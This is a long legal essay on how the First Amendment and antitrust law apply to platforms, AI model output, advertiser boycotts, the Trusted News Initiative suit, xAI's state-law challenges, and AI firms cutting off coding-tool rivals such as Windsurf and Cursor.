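Under those principles, an order to host someone else's views raises a First Amendment problem only if it would alter or disrupt the host's own expression. Facebook and YouTube met this condition on their main feeds because they rank posts, label some and remove others under written standards, which produces a distinctive compilation. They let nearly everything through, but the parade organisers had also admitted almost everyone and were still protected. Texas legislators wanted to correct the mix of opinions on the platforms, and a state may not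 restrict private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". That purpose would fail even the less demanding test from *Turner*.

Kagan agreed that the public needs access to information from many sources. She wrote that government could protect that access through "varied measures, like enforcing competition laws". Six justices joined that passage. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, takes it to mean that laws that do not target the editorial process, including competition laws, face less demanding review. Berin Szóka's *The First Amendment’s red line between the expressive and commercial realms* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from the cases since 1945. He argues that government may use antitrust law against how a platform does business, but not against its choices about which content or opinions to carry.

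Black's distinction therefore survives *Moody*. A platform that joined a boycott could not escape the Sherman Act by calling the boycott an editorial decision. But *Moody* also limits how the distinction can be used, since a state could not rely on competition law to obtain the balance of opinion that Texas failed to get directly.

The Court left much undecided. In a footnote, Kagan said the Court was not addressing feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' online behavior and show them what they seem to want, without applying independent content standards. She also suggested that carrying direct messages may involve so little editing that a state could regulate it more freely than a feed.

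Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion but wrote separately about automation. She thought that if people decide to remove posts on some subject and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects that decision even though software deletes the posts. She also asked, without answering, whether "a human being with First Amendment rights" has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave the tool to determine what counts as hateful. Alito, writing for himself and two other justices, raised much the same doubt about algorithms that even their makers do not fully understand, so four of the nine justices have expressed it.

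### Whether a model's answers are its maker's speech

In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Corbin Barthold (2026) argues on two grounds that the First Amendment protects what AI models produce.

One argument for protecting AI output rests on the rights of readers. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that the Post Office could not make Corliss Lamont return a postcard before it would deliver his copy of a Chinese political magazine. Lamont had a right to receive it, whatever rights its foreign publisher had. The Court had earlier reversed a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction for possessing an obscene book, because a bookseller who is liable for the contents of every book will stock fewer of them, leaving the public with less to read. Barthold applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that a state restricts what people can read when it makes a company liable for its model's answers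 or bans some of them, even if no human wrote the words.

The reader's right, however, applies only against the government. Lamont could assert it against the Post Office, but he could not have used it to make the magazine's publisher sell him a subscription. A person banned by an AI company is like a reader whom a publisher refuses to serve, so Barthold's argument would not restore the account.

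The other argument treats the company as an editor. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) against Colorado, Elon Musk's AI company xAI describes the stages at which a developer makes choices. The developer selects the text a model learns from. It then writes or approves sample answers for the model to imitate, deciding, for example, whether a question about climate change and wildfires should get only the evidence or a more guarded answer. Next, it has the model's own answers rated under rules that may reward or penalize bluntness. It also writes a hidden set of instructions, called the system prompt, that accompanies every conversation, and it may use filters to check an answer before the user sees it.

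As an example, the complaint says a developer in Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets could train a model on selected material until it named Oklahoma City's Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, rather than Denver's Nikola Jokić, as the best player. xAI also quotes its own system prompt, which instructs Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated.

This evidence does help the company. Kagan distinguished feeds that apply content standards from feeds that only follow the user's clicks, and a chatbot with written instructions about controversial subjects belongs in the first group. Barthold adds that the public already sees chatbots that way. When Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of Vikings and Nazi soldiers in early 2024, people blamed Google, and Google changed the system.

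In Barrett's terms, an AI company's rules are human choices, but it is less clear that any particular answer is one. An editor at the *Herald* could read a column before printing it, whereas nobody at an AI company reads an answer before the user does, and the user has supplied the question, the direction and often most of the facts. Barthold replies that the parade organisers did not edit the marchers' messages either, and that Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land. He considers it enough that somebody made a choice at some point in the process and that the product is expressive.

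That test seems too generous. Somebody makes choices in the design of all software, so nearly every case would depend on the test's second half. A chatbot's essay on immigration is plainly expressive, but a score from 1 to 100 that the same model gives a job applicant is much less so, especially if an employer uses it to reject people. Barthold accepts that a state may ban the use of a model for racially discriminatory hiring. Kagan's approach of looking at each function of a platform separately seems better suited to a product with so many uses. Under that approach, an AI company edits when it decides what its model will say about a disputed subject, but may not be editing when it decides how many requests a customer can send per minute.

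Yiyang Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, also concludes that current law protects AI-generated content and probably forbids most regulation of how platforms moderate, but thinks the law has gone wrong. Mei argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the free circulation of information to protecting an editor's control over its own expression. In Mei's view, companies can now use the First Amendment to defeat laws meant to protect children, elections and the victims of fake pornography, and the amendment has started to work as "a generalized veto on governance itself". Mei calls for a new theory that accounts for automated production and for how few companies control public communication.

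As history, this fits the cases well. In 1945 Black wanted news to reach readers from many sources, and in *Tornillo* the editor's control over the page took priority. But Mei also describes an administration that has punished speech it dislikes, for example by excluding the Associated Press from White House events because it would not adopt the president's preferred name for the Gulf of Mexico. It isn't obvious that the same government should get more power to decide what AI models say. A more modest reform might leave the models' answers alone and regulate whom the companies serve and on what terms, which is closer to what the Court allowed in 1945.

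### What courts have said so far

The only judge in these disputes to address a chatbot's answers directly was sceptical that they count as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI because her teenage son took his own life after conversations with one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused to dismiss it, writing that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (LLMs are the large language models behind chatbots). Barthold reports that she relied on Barrett's question about human choice. Her ruling binds no other court and decided only that the case could proceed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed it.

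The ruling may still matter, because other judges have drawn on Barrett's concurrence. Barthold complains that a federal appeals court and a North Carolina trial court have treated questions Barrett raised as if she had answered them.

xAI has brought the other main cases. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers to post general information about their training data, such as where it came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued as the law took effect in early 2026, arguing that it compelled the company to speak. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March to suspend the law, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

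Bernal thought the required statements were probably commercial speech because they help buyers compare models. Commercial speech gets less protection than political speech, and he had to choose between two tests for it. The more lenient one lets a state require factual and uncontroversial disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial interest. Bernal chose the stricter one, which asks whether the law goes further than it needs to, and found it too early to answer that question. He warned California that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning eventually. The company's appeal was pending in June 2026.

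xAI had argued that the law was really an attempt to root out bias in training data. Bernal rejected this, finding nothing in the statute that tried to steer what models say. His decision is therefore about notices on a company's website. Whether Grok's answers are speech did not have to be decided, and a ruling on appeal may not decide it either.

The Colorado suit comes closer to that question. The state's 2024 AI Act required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about such things as jobs, loans and housing. The Act's definition of that term excluded the use of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". According to xAI, this exclusion turned the law into a command to build one side's opinions into Grok, with a $20,000 penalty for each violation. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the U.S. Justice Department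 joined its side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the Trump administration's first move in court to limit the states' power to regulate AI.

In its complaint, xAI warns that whoever owns the dominant models "can quietly alter what counts as 'truth'" and filter out inconvenient facts. That is a fair description of the private power that worried Frankfurter in 1945. xAI offers it as a reason to keep the government away from such models, but it is equally a reason to be careful about who owns them.

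No judge has ruled on xAI's argument. In a *Minute Order* of 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung (2026) approved an agreement under which Colorado will not enforce the Act, or any replacement passed in the same session, until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI need not make that request until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. The legislature replaced the Act on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

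The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general scheduled a hearing on the draft rules for 26 October (Jordan Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). Business groups have asked him to reconsider the rules, partly because they leave so little time to comply (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). The new law is narrower than the one it replaces. Among other duties, it requires developers to give their business customers documents on a system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data (Mills, 2026). To the extent that xAI's complaint is now about such documents, its case will be more like the one in California.

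xAI also sued Minnesota in July 2026 over a ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the court refused an injunction on 4 September, mainly because the company had waited three months to sue, and said nothing about whether its First Amendment claim was likely to succeed. xAI has appealed.

### Three decisions by one company

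Arden, the hypothetical company with 40 per cent of the market for AI models, makes three decisions in the same week. It stops its chatbot from writing for or against a ballot measure on rent control. It closes the account of Maria Lund, who chairs the campaign for the measure, after an executive sees her on television. It also moves requests from Quill, a start-up whose coding tool competes with Arden's own, into a slower queue, where each answer takes nine seconds instead of two.

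The refusal to write about rent control most resembles editing. If the state ordered Arden to answer such requests, its model would have to produce text on a political subject that the company had chosen to avoid, which is very close to what Florida required of the *Herald*. Arden's claim would be just as strong if the chatbot refused to help only one side. Lund's supporters might reasonably find that outrageous, and their remedy would be to say so and use Bexley's model. When another company builds the model into a writing tool under its own brand, Arden's claim is weaker because readers may not know that Arden is involved, but an order would still dictate what the model writes.

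Closing the account of Lund, who used the chatbot for her bakery's bookkeeping, is harder to classify. Arden can call the ban political expression, and it did have a political motive. But under *Moody* a court would ask whether serving her would alter anything Arden says, and the chatbot would produce the same spreadsheets for her as for anyone else.

Social media companies have a better argument than Arden for banning users, because a banned user's posts would otherwise appear in other people's feeds and change what the platform offers them. Only Lund sees her conversations. In 2023 the Supreme Court allowed a Colorado web designer to refuse to make wedding websites for same-sex couples, but the case was about which messages the designer had to create, and she had agreed to serve gay customers who wanted other things. Arden is refusing to serve Lund no matter what she asks for.

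None of this gives Lund a claim. Arden is not the government, it acted alone, and losing one baker as a customer does no visible harm to competition. She would need a statute that protects customers from discrimination over their politics, and federal public accommodations law does not provide that protection. If her state passed such a statute, Arden would have a First Amendment defence, though probably a weaker one than it has for refusing to discuss rent control.

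Slowing Quill's traffic most resembles the AP by-laws in the 1945 case. Arden supplies a material from which Quill makes its product, but on worse terms because Quill competes with it. AP likewise made it harder, but not impossible, for applicants who threatened a member's local business to join. Arden has made no judgment about what Quill or its users say, and an order to return Quill to the ordinary queue would not change what any model writes. Under Szóka's distinction between business practices and editorial judgments, the slowdown is a business practice.

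It is also probably lawful, because Arden acted alone and 40 per cent of the market is unlikely to amount to monopoly power. Without a neutrality rule for model providers like the one Ramzanali and Wheeler propose, Quill would have to show that Bexley and Croft had agreed with Arden to slow it down too. If they had, the case would closely resemble AP, and Arden could not invoke freedom of the press as a defence.

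Arden might try to make the third decision look like the first. Suppose it leaves Quill's traffic alone but trains its model to refuse any request to write code for Quill's product. In form, Arden is choosing what the model will say. The Supreme Court considered a similar choice in *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951). A newspaper that reached nearly every family in an Ohio town refused advertisements from merchants who also advertised on a new local radio station. Editors ordinarily decide what to print, but the paper was refusing the advertisements to destroy a competitor, and the Court found an attempt to monopolise. It found that the order to stop did not violate press freedom, and cited *Associated Press*. Arden has far less power over its market than that newspaper had, so Quill would probably lose on monopoly power before a court considered Arden's claim to be an editor.

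## Suits over news organisations and advertisers acting together against speakers

Two recent lawsuits allege the kind of agreement Quill would have to prove against Arden, Bexley and Croft. In one, a group of small publishers accuses large news organisations of working with internet platforms to have the publishers removed. In the other, X (formerly Twitter) accuses advertisers of acting together to withdraw their spending. The defendants in both cases say they shared information and then each decided independently.

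### The Trusted News Initiative

The BBC set up the Trusted News Initiative in 2019 so that news organisations and technology companies could warn one another about false stories. In 2023, Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group founded by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and several other online publishers sued four members of the initiative: the Washington Post, the BBC, Reuters and AP. AP is again defending itself against a claim under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

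The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2025) sets out both sides' accounts. The plaintiffs allege that the four agreed with Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter to exclude publishers whose reporting on COVID-19 and American politics challenged their own. Those publishers' claims included that the virus was man-made, that masks did not stop it from spreading, and that catching it protected people better than a vaccine. The plaintiffs, who have not sued the platforms, say the platforms then banned them or quietly hid their posts, and that they lost advertising, donations and website visits as a result.

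The defendants describe an information-sharing partnership against harmful disinformation. They say that, at most, members decided together what to count as misinformation and some flagged examples, and that each platform then applied its own rules. Reuters denies breaking the antitrust laws, as Arcieri reported in *DOJ Backs RFK Jr.’s Anti-Vaccine Group Case Against News Outlets* (2025).

Suppose a reporter in one newsroom discovers that a popular quotation from a health minister is invented, and emails everyone in the partnership. The other newsrooms leave the quotation out. Facebook's staff check it against their own policy and delete the posts, while YouTube's staff read the email and leave the videos up. If the defendants are right, YouTube has done nothing wrong, because nobody had promised to act on the warning. If the plaintiffs are right, YouTube has broken a promise, and someone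 will soon call to complain. A court would want to know about such a call because it would be evidence that the promise existed.

### Viewpoint competition as competition

The Justice Department filed its statement of interest, which gives the government's view of the law in a dispute between other parties, on 11 July 2025. The department backed the group's legal argument but took no position on whether the allegations were true or whether the judge should dismiss the suit. Kennedy, who founded the group, had stepped down as its chairman in December 2024 and was health secretary by the time of the filing.

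The department was answering one line in the defendants' brief, where they contended that "suppressing competition in the marketplace of ideas" is not an antitrust injury, the kind of harm the antitrust laws exist to prevent. Every private plaintiff has to show such an injury, so if the defendants were right, the suit would fail even if the conspiracy was real.

The department replied that much online news is free, and that even outlets that charge compete on accuracy, perspective and trust as well as price. An agreement that removes some perspectives therefore gives readers a worse product, much as passengers would get a worse flight if the airlines agreed to stop serving food. The department quoted Hand on the "multitude of tongues" and Black on diverse sources. Hand is the better authority here because he counted the loss of different accounts as part of the harm, whereas Black mentioned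 diverse sources only to reject a constitutional defence.

The defendants had relied on cases about politicians, including a 2017 decision in which a federal appeals court rejected an antitrust claim by presidential candidates excluded from the televised debates. The department answered that those candidates were competing for office, whereas the plaintiffs here were competing for audiences and had lost income. This distinction sensibly limits the theory. The novelist whose politics led three AI companies to ban them jointly could use the theory if the ban reduced sales to readers who wanted their books, but someone who only wanted to argue about politics with a chatbot could not.

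The argument is fairly strong under antitrust law. The Supreme Court has long treated quality as something firms compete over, and there's no obvious reason to exclude the quality that matters most to people who buy news. The harm is much harder to prove, because some readers want to hear that masks do not work and others pay a newspaper to keep such claims out. A judge who decides that the news became worse because one opinion grew scarcer comes close to correcting the balance of opinion, which a state may not do under *Moody*. A court could reduce that danger by measuring audiences instead of opinions, asking whether readers lost access to publishers they had been choosing and whether they had anywhere else to go.

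### Dentists, electricians and misinformation

The department thought either side's account might be enough to show an agreement. Competing newsrooms that decide together what counts as misinformation have made a joint decision about part of their businesses. Even exchanging information with a competitor can be concerted action, though it is not necessarily an unreasonable restraint.

The department proposed a quick answer for some agreements, based on *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Dental insurers in Indiana wanted patients' x-rays to check whether treatment was necessary, and a group of dentists agreed not to send them. The Supreme Court held that the harm in competitors jointly withholding a service their customers wanted was clear without an elaborate study of the industry, and that the dentists had to justify their agreement. The dentists argued that insurers who looked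 only at x-rays might refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Court did not accept that competitors may keep information from customers because the customers might use it badly.

That answer is a problem for anyone who defends a joint ban on misinformation on the ground that people might act foolishly after reading it. The department put *Associated Press* in the same category as the dentists' case. By the department's reasoning, competitors who agreed on which views to carry would immediately need to justify the agreement.

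The comparison fits some of the possible agreements better than others. Facebook and YouTube compete to carry people's posts, so an agreement between them to drop certain views would closely resemble the dentists' promise to withhold x-rays. If the Washington Post and Reuters promise each other not to report a claim, they limit their own reporting, and Children's Health Defense remains free to print the claim. If they persuade the platforms to agree to drop Children's Health Defense, they are using someone else's service to keep a competitor from readers, and the case begins to resemble AP's.

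The department proposed a fuller inquiry for voluntary standards and shared warnings, citing *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988). That case concerned an electrical code that a private association publishes and many state and local governments adopt as law. When a maker of plastic tubing for electrical wires sought the code's approval, the steel-tubing industry recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law, but also recognised that common standards can help buyers if safeguards prevent people with a financial interest in the result from biasing the process.

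Under this approach, if members of the Trusted News Initiative could ignore a warning without consequences, a court would weigh the initiative's benefits against its harms. The benefits might be considerable, because ten newsrooms would not each have to spend a morning checking the same invented quotation. Jointly enforcing a standard deserves more suspicion than jointly defining one. The department also warned that a standard may be voluntary in name only. A court would therefore want to know who wrote the definitions of misinformation, whether an accused publisher could respond, and what happened when a platform did not act on a warning.

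The department announced this framework in less cautious terms. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Justice Department Files Statement of Interest on Suppression of Competition* (2025) quotes Abigail Slater, then head of the Antitrust Division, condemning companies that "deplatform independent voices and protect legacy media". A reader could easily think the government had found that companies had done this. No ruling on the defendants' motion appears to have followed.

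The defendants have a good objection even to the cautious version. When four newsrooms say together that a story is false, they are publishing, and Black's distinction protects publishing. Newsrooms also collaborate on investigations that discredit people, and the subjects usually lose some of their audience. If a shared conclusion were enough to cause years of litigation, newsrooms would have a reason not to publish their doubts. The objection is much weaker when a promise binds a platform to remove somebody, because without the promise the platform could still read the newsrooms' conclusion and decide for itself.

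### X and its advertisers

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and relaxed its rules on what users could post, and many advertisers left. The company, now called X, sued in Texas in August 2024, accusing the World Federation of Advertisers and several large companies of an illegal boycott that had cost it billions of dollars.

The suit centred on the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which members of the federation had founded in 2019, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026). GARM worked on "brand safety", which means keeping a company's advertisements away from material that might embarrass it. X said that GARM's members had used its standards to organise a joint withdrawal of advertising. The defendants replied that the facts could plausibly show only "individual decisions about their individual advertising plans", as MediaPost's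 *WFA, Advertisers Press Judge To Throw Out Musk 'Boycott' Suit* reports. Some of X's own exhibits supported the defendants, including an email in which GARM's leader told an advertiser that such decisions were up to each member.

Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's suit on 26 March 2026 without deciding whether there had been a boycott. She ruled that the claim would fail even if everything X alleged were true, because X had not suffered an antitrust injury. Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content*, a hostile commentary on X's case, quotes her opinion at length.

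Boyle began with the principle that antitrust law protects competition, not particular competitors. A company that loses customers to another company has suffered from competition itself. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026), losing revenue or having to cut prices would not help X's case. The judge then looked for harm to competition in two places.

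Boyle first considered competition among social networks. X had relied on a case in which a hospital accused a medical network of excluding it to secure the business of a larger hospital. She saw nothing similar here. Pinterest, which competes with X for advertising money, was a defendant, but X had not alleged that Pinterest or any other social network was behind the boycott, or that the advertisers were trying to help one of them dominate the market.

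Boyle then considered competition among the advertisers. In a 1914 case, lumber retailers had tried to remain the only route to the customer by circulating the names of wholesalers who sold directly to the public, so that other retailers would stop buying from them. GARM's members, by contrast, bought advertising space for their own use and did not try to stop X from selling it to anyone else. LegalReader's *Federal Court Dismisses Twitter Lawsuit Against Jaded Advertisers* (2026) quotes her as saying that they had imposed no "'do not dare go around us' restriction".

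Boyle dismissed the case with prejudice, so X may not file the claim again with better allegations. X's complaint ran to 165 paragraphs, and she thought X would have included any facts that could have saved it.

Boyle's opinion is vulnerable because it treats a promise among advertisers to stay away from X as though it were a set of separate decisions. She wrote that X's only harm was "that its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X", in a passage that Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm for one defendant, has published. Section 1 exists because choosing collectively is different from choosing individually. If a toothpaste company leaves X on its own, X can win it back with a discount, and some other brand may buy the space because it has become cheap. If twenty companies have promised one another to stay away, a discount will not bring back any of them.

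### The appeal

X appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. The American Antitrust Institute, which generally favours strong enforcement, filed a brief supporting neither side, described in its *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine*. The institute argues that Boyle confused two questions. It says that to decide whether a plaintiff has suffered an antitrust injury, a court should assume that the defendants broke the law and ask whether the plaintiff's loss came from the part of their conduct that reduced competition. Whether they reduced competition at all is a separate question, which concerns whether they broke the law.

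On that approach, X passes the test for injury. X says that buyers with combined market power boycotted a seller, and the lost sales follow directly from that boycott. The Supreme Court's decision in *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948) gives this some support. It allowed Californian beet growers to sue sugar refiners that had agreed on the price they would pay for beets. Like X, the growers were suppliers complaining about a combination of their own customers.

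Professor John Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, goes further and takes X's side. He objects to the idea that a boycott harms its target in the relevant sense only if the target's competitors are involved. He argues that when members of a trade association bargain jointly with a trading partner, the partner suffers the harm directly. He cites the Indiana dentists' case and two others in which professionals acted together against their customers. Those cases show that such agreements can harm competition, but the government brought all three, and it does not have to prove an antitrust injury. The beet growers' case is a closer match because private parties brought it.

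The institute is probably right about the order of the questions, but X could still lose. X would have to make a plausible case that there was an agreement and that it damaged the market for advertising, for example by pushing prices below what buyers acting separately would have paid. The advertisers presumably spent much of the money they withheld from X elsewhere. The institute takes no position on whether X has alleged enough.

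The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade association, is no longer in the case. In *WFA and X settle over GARM litigation* (2026), dated 29 July, it promised not to restart GARM, which it had closed in August 2024, or to form anything similar. X is still pursuing ten advertisers, including Mars, Nestlé, CVS, Shell and Lego. The Justice Department took X's side in August, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). The brands have since asked the court to uphold the dismissal, arguing that X sued only because it lost customers after Musk took over, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*. The appeal is pending.

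Even if X wins the appeal, its case will differ from the one against AP. AP's members withheld news from papers that competed with them. The advertisers, except for Pinterest, do not compete with X, and they withheld their own money and advertisements. X remained free to publish whatever it liked. Losing income can silence a publisher as surely as losing news, so this difference does not settle the matter, but it makes the remedy harder to design. A court could forbid advertisers to coordinate in future, much as the decree barred AP's admission rules, but ordering them to return to X would force them to speak in a place they had chosen to avoid.

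### Rumble and the advertising agencies

Rumble, a video platform popular with conservatives, made similar claims in August 2024 against the federation, the drinks company Diageo, and the advertising firms WPP and GroupM. The defendants denied any agreement and accused Rumble of trying to "force advertisers to speak on its platform". Boyle dismissed this case too, but only because it had no real connection with Texas. JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit* reports that she dismissed it without prejudice and did not address the merits, so the ruling adds nothing to her reasoning in X's case.

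The FTC has won more by settlement than either company has in court. In 2025 it allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its competitor Interpublic on condition that Omnicom not steer clients' money away from publishers because of their politics. A client may still tell Omnicom where it does not want its ads to appear. The FTC reasoned that the merger would leave fewer agencies, which could coordinate more easily.

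The condition has some justification, because an agency that applies one list of forbidden websites to all its clients makes the same choice for competing companies, some of which may never have looked at the list. But the condition also restricts what Omnicom does on its own, which Black's distinction does not cover. Omnicom agreed to it to get a merger approved, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed it after a trial. Ars Technica's *Is it illegal to not buy ads on X?* reports that two critics at the advocacy group Public Knowledge called the terms "unusual". One of them, Lisa Macpherson, said the FTC was using antitrust concepts to control information on the Trump administration's behalf.

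A court has found evidence for part of that charge. During an inquiry into advertising boycotts, the FTC demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had reported on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts on X. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan temporarily blocked the demand after finding that "retaliatory animus" lay behind it (Techdirt, *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack*, 2025). The FTC appealed, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that rarely has much in common with Media Matters, filed a brief supporting the watchdog.

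NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, has also sued the FTC. In October 2026, judges of the federal appeals court in Washington questioned its lawyer about what harm the FTC's investigation and the merger settlement had done to the company, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. NewsGuard's business is publishing opinions about publishers. If an advertising agency can no longer act on those opinions when it places advertisements, the opinions are worth less to the agency, even though NewsGuard remains free to publish them.

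GARM closed within days of X's lawsuit, after an investigation by Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. Techdirt calls this jawboning and argues that the only people who lost their freedom to speak were those who had run GARM. That goes too far if GARM was organising a boycott, which no court has decided. But X got what it wanted from GARM even though it lost in the trial court, and an association with less money than the advertisers' federation would have even more reason to give in early.

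This gives judges a reason to ask for solid proof of an agreement before they let an investigation or a lawsuit go far, since the process can force an organisation to close even if it would have won. It does not show that the Justice Department is wrong about viewpoint competition. McCormick had grounds to suspect Roosevelt's motives in 1942, but that did not justify AP's by-laws.

### Boycotts for political ends

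The Constitution protects some boycotts, though the advertisers have not needed that protection so far. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white-owned stores to demand desegregated schools, Black police officers, and an end to officials calling grown men "boy". The merchants sued, and a state court ordered the organisers to pay more than $1.2 million for lost business. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), holding that the First Amendment protected the peaceful parts of the boycott and that the merchants could recover only for losses caused by violence.

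The organisers posted people outside the stores to write down the names of Black customers, then read the names aloud at meetings. The Court held that this was protected too, because speech is still protected when it embarrasses people into joining.

Eight years later the Court refused to protect a boycott by about a hundred private lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly defended people too poor to pay, for $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In 1983 they agreed to take no new cases until the city paid more. The courts could barely function, and the city gave in within about two weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) the justices accepted that the old fees were low and that better pay might produce a better defence, but held unanimously that *Claiborne* did not protect the lawyers. A majority found the boycott illegal per se.

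The Court distinguished the two boycotts mainly by what the participants stood to gain. The lawyers were competitors who wanted a higher price for their services, while the shoppers had nothing to sell and were asking for equal treatment to which the Constitution already entitled them. The lawyers' sincere concern for their clients did not change this, just as AP's members could not rely on their good motives in 1945.

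An unselfish purpose is not always enough either. A few months before *Claiborne*, the Court ruled against dockworkers who had refused to unload Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. They wanted nothing for themselves, but their refusal broke a labour law against drawing neutral companies into a dispute. The Court held that the First Amendment did not excuse it. *Claiborne* therefore protects consumers who campaign for political change better than people who refuse to do business in their own trade.

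### Where advertisers and fact-checkers fall

If X could prove a boycott, its advertisers would resemble the lawyers more than the shoppers. They are businesses, and brand safety is about protecting the value of a brand, although they were also customers, as the shoppers were, and some of their executives may have been disgusted by what they saw on X. Boyle quoted GARM's "avowed commitment to furthering [their] economic interests" when she explained that GARM was the advertisers acting for themselves. That description helped the advertisers on antitrust injury, but it would weaken any later claim to protection under *Claiborne*.

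The advertisers would have a stronger claim if they had agreed to leave until X banned racist abuse, had said so publicly, and had given up cheap and effective advertising to do it. Most companies would have mixed motives, and the Supreme Court has not said how to treat a boycott with both moral and commercial aims. These questions do not arise when an advertiser decides independently to leave X.

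Fact-checkers that work independently have a stronger legal position than the advertisers. Publishing a verdict is speech, even when ten fact-checkers publish the same one. Under *Claiborne*, they may name the publishers they distrust and urge people to avoid them. Children's Health Defense made accusations of this kind against the fact-checker PolitiFact in its separate, unsuccessful suit against Meta.

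The newsrooms in the Trusted News Initiative are in a weaker position because they compete for readers with the publishers they flagged. They may have acted entirely out of concern for public health, but they also stood to gain if their competitors disappeared from Facebook, and the lawyers' case shows that good intentions count for little once competitors have agreed on a boycott. If the plaintiffs could prove that the platforms had promised to remove whatever the newsrooms flagged, a court could forbid that promise and leave the rest of the partnership alone. The newsrooms could still publish corrections and email one another about invented quotations, and each platform would decide for itself how to respond.

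## OpenAI and Anthropic cutting off coding companies on their own

X has to show that its advertisers made an agreement with one another. Nobody had to look for an agreement when Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf in 2025, or when OpenAI announced in 2026 that it would cut off Windsurf's competitor Cursor, because each company made its decision alone and gave its reasons in public.

Windsurf and Cursor make editors in which a programmer can ask an AI model to write or correct software. They rent most of their models from other companies through an API and let users choose among them. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, so both were supplying models to a competitor.

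### Windsurf

In mid-2025 news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Anthropic soon withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to three Claude models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude* reports that Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained of "less than five days of notice". Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity through other suppliers, but not enough. It therefore removed the models for free and trial users and offered them Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. Anyone who still wanted Claude had to buy an API key from Anthropic and enter it in the editor.

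Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf was the main reason for the cutoff. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to use it for lasting partnerships. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity and that Anthropic's conduct would harm many others in the industry. OpenAI's purchase fell through that July, and Cognition, another coding company, bought Windsurf instead.

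### Cursor

SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. Until then, OpenAI would not supply Cursor with any new models, including its next one, Astra.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* attributes the decision to cut off Cursor to "our experience with Elon Musk's companies violating contracts". OpenAI accuses Twitter of breaking a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and adds that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. OpenAI's contract gave it only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed hands, and OpenAI said it was giving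 the longest notice the contract provided.

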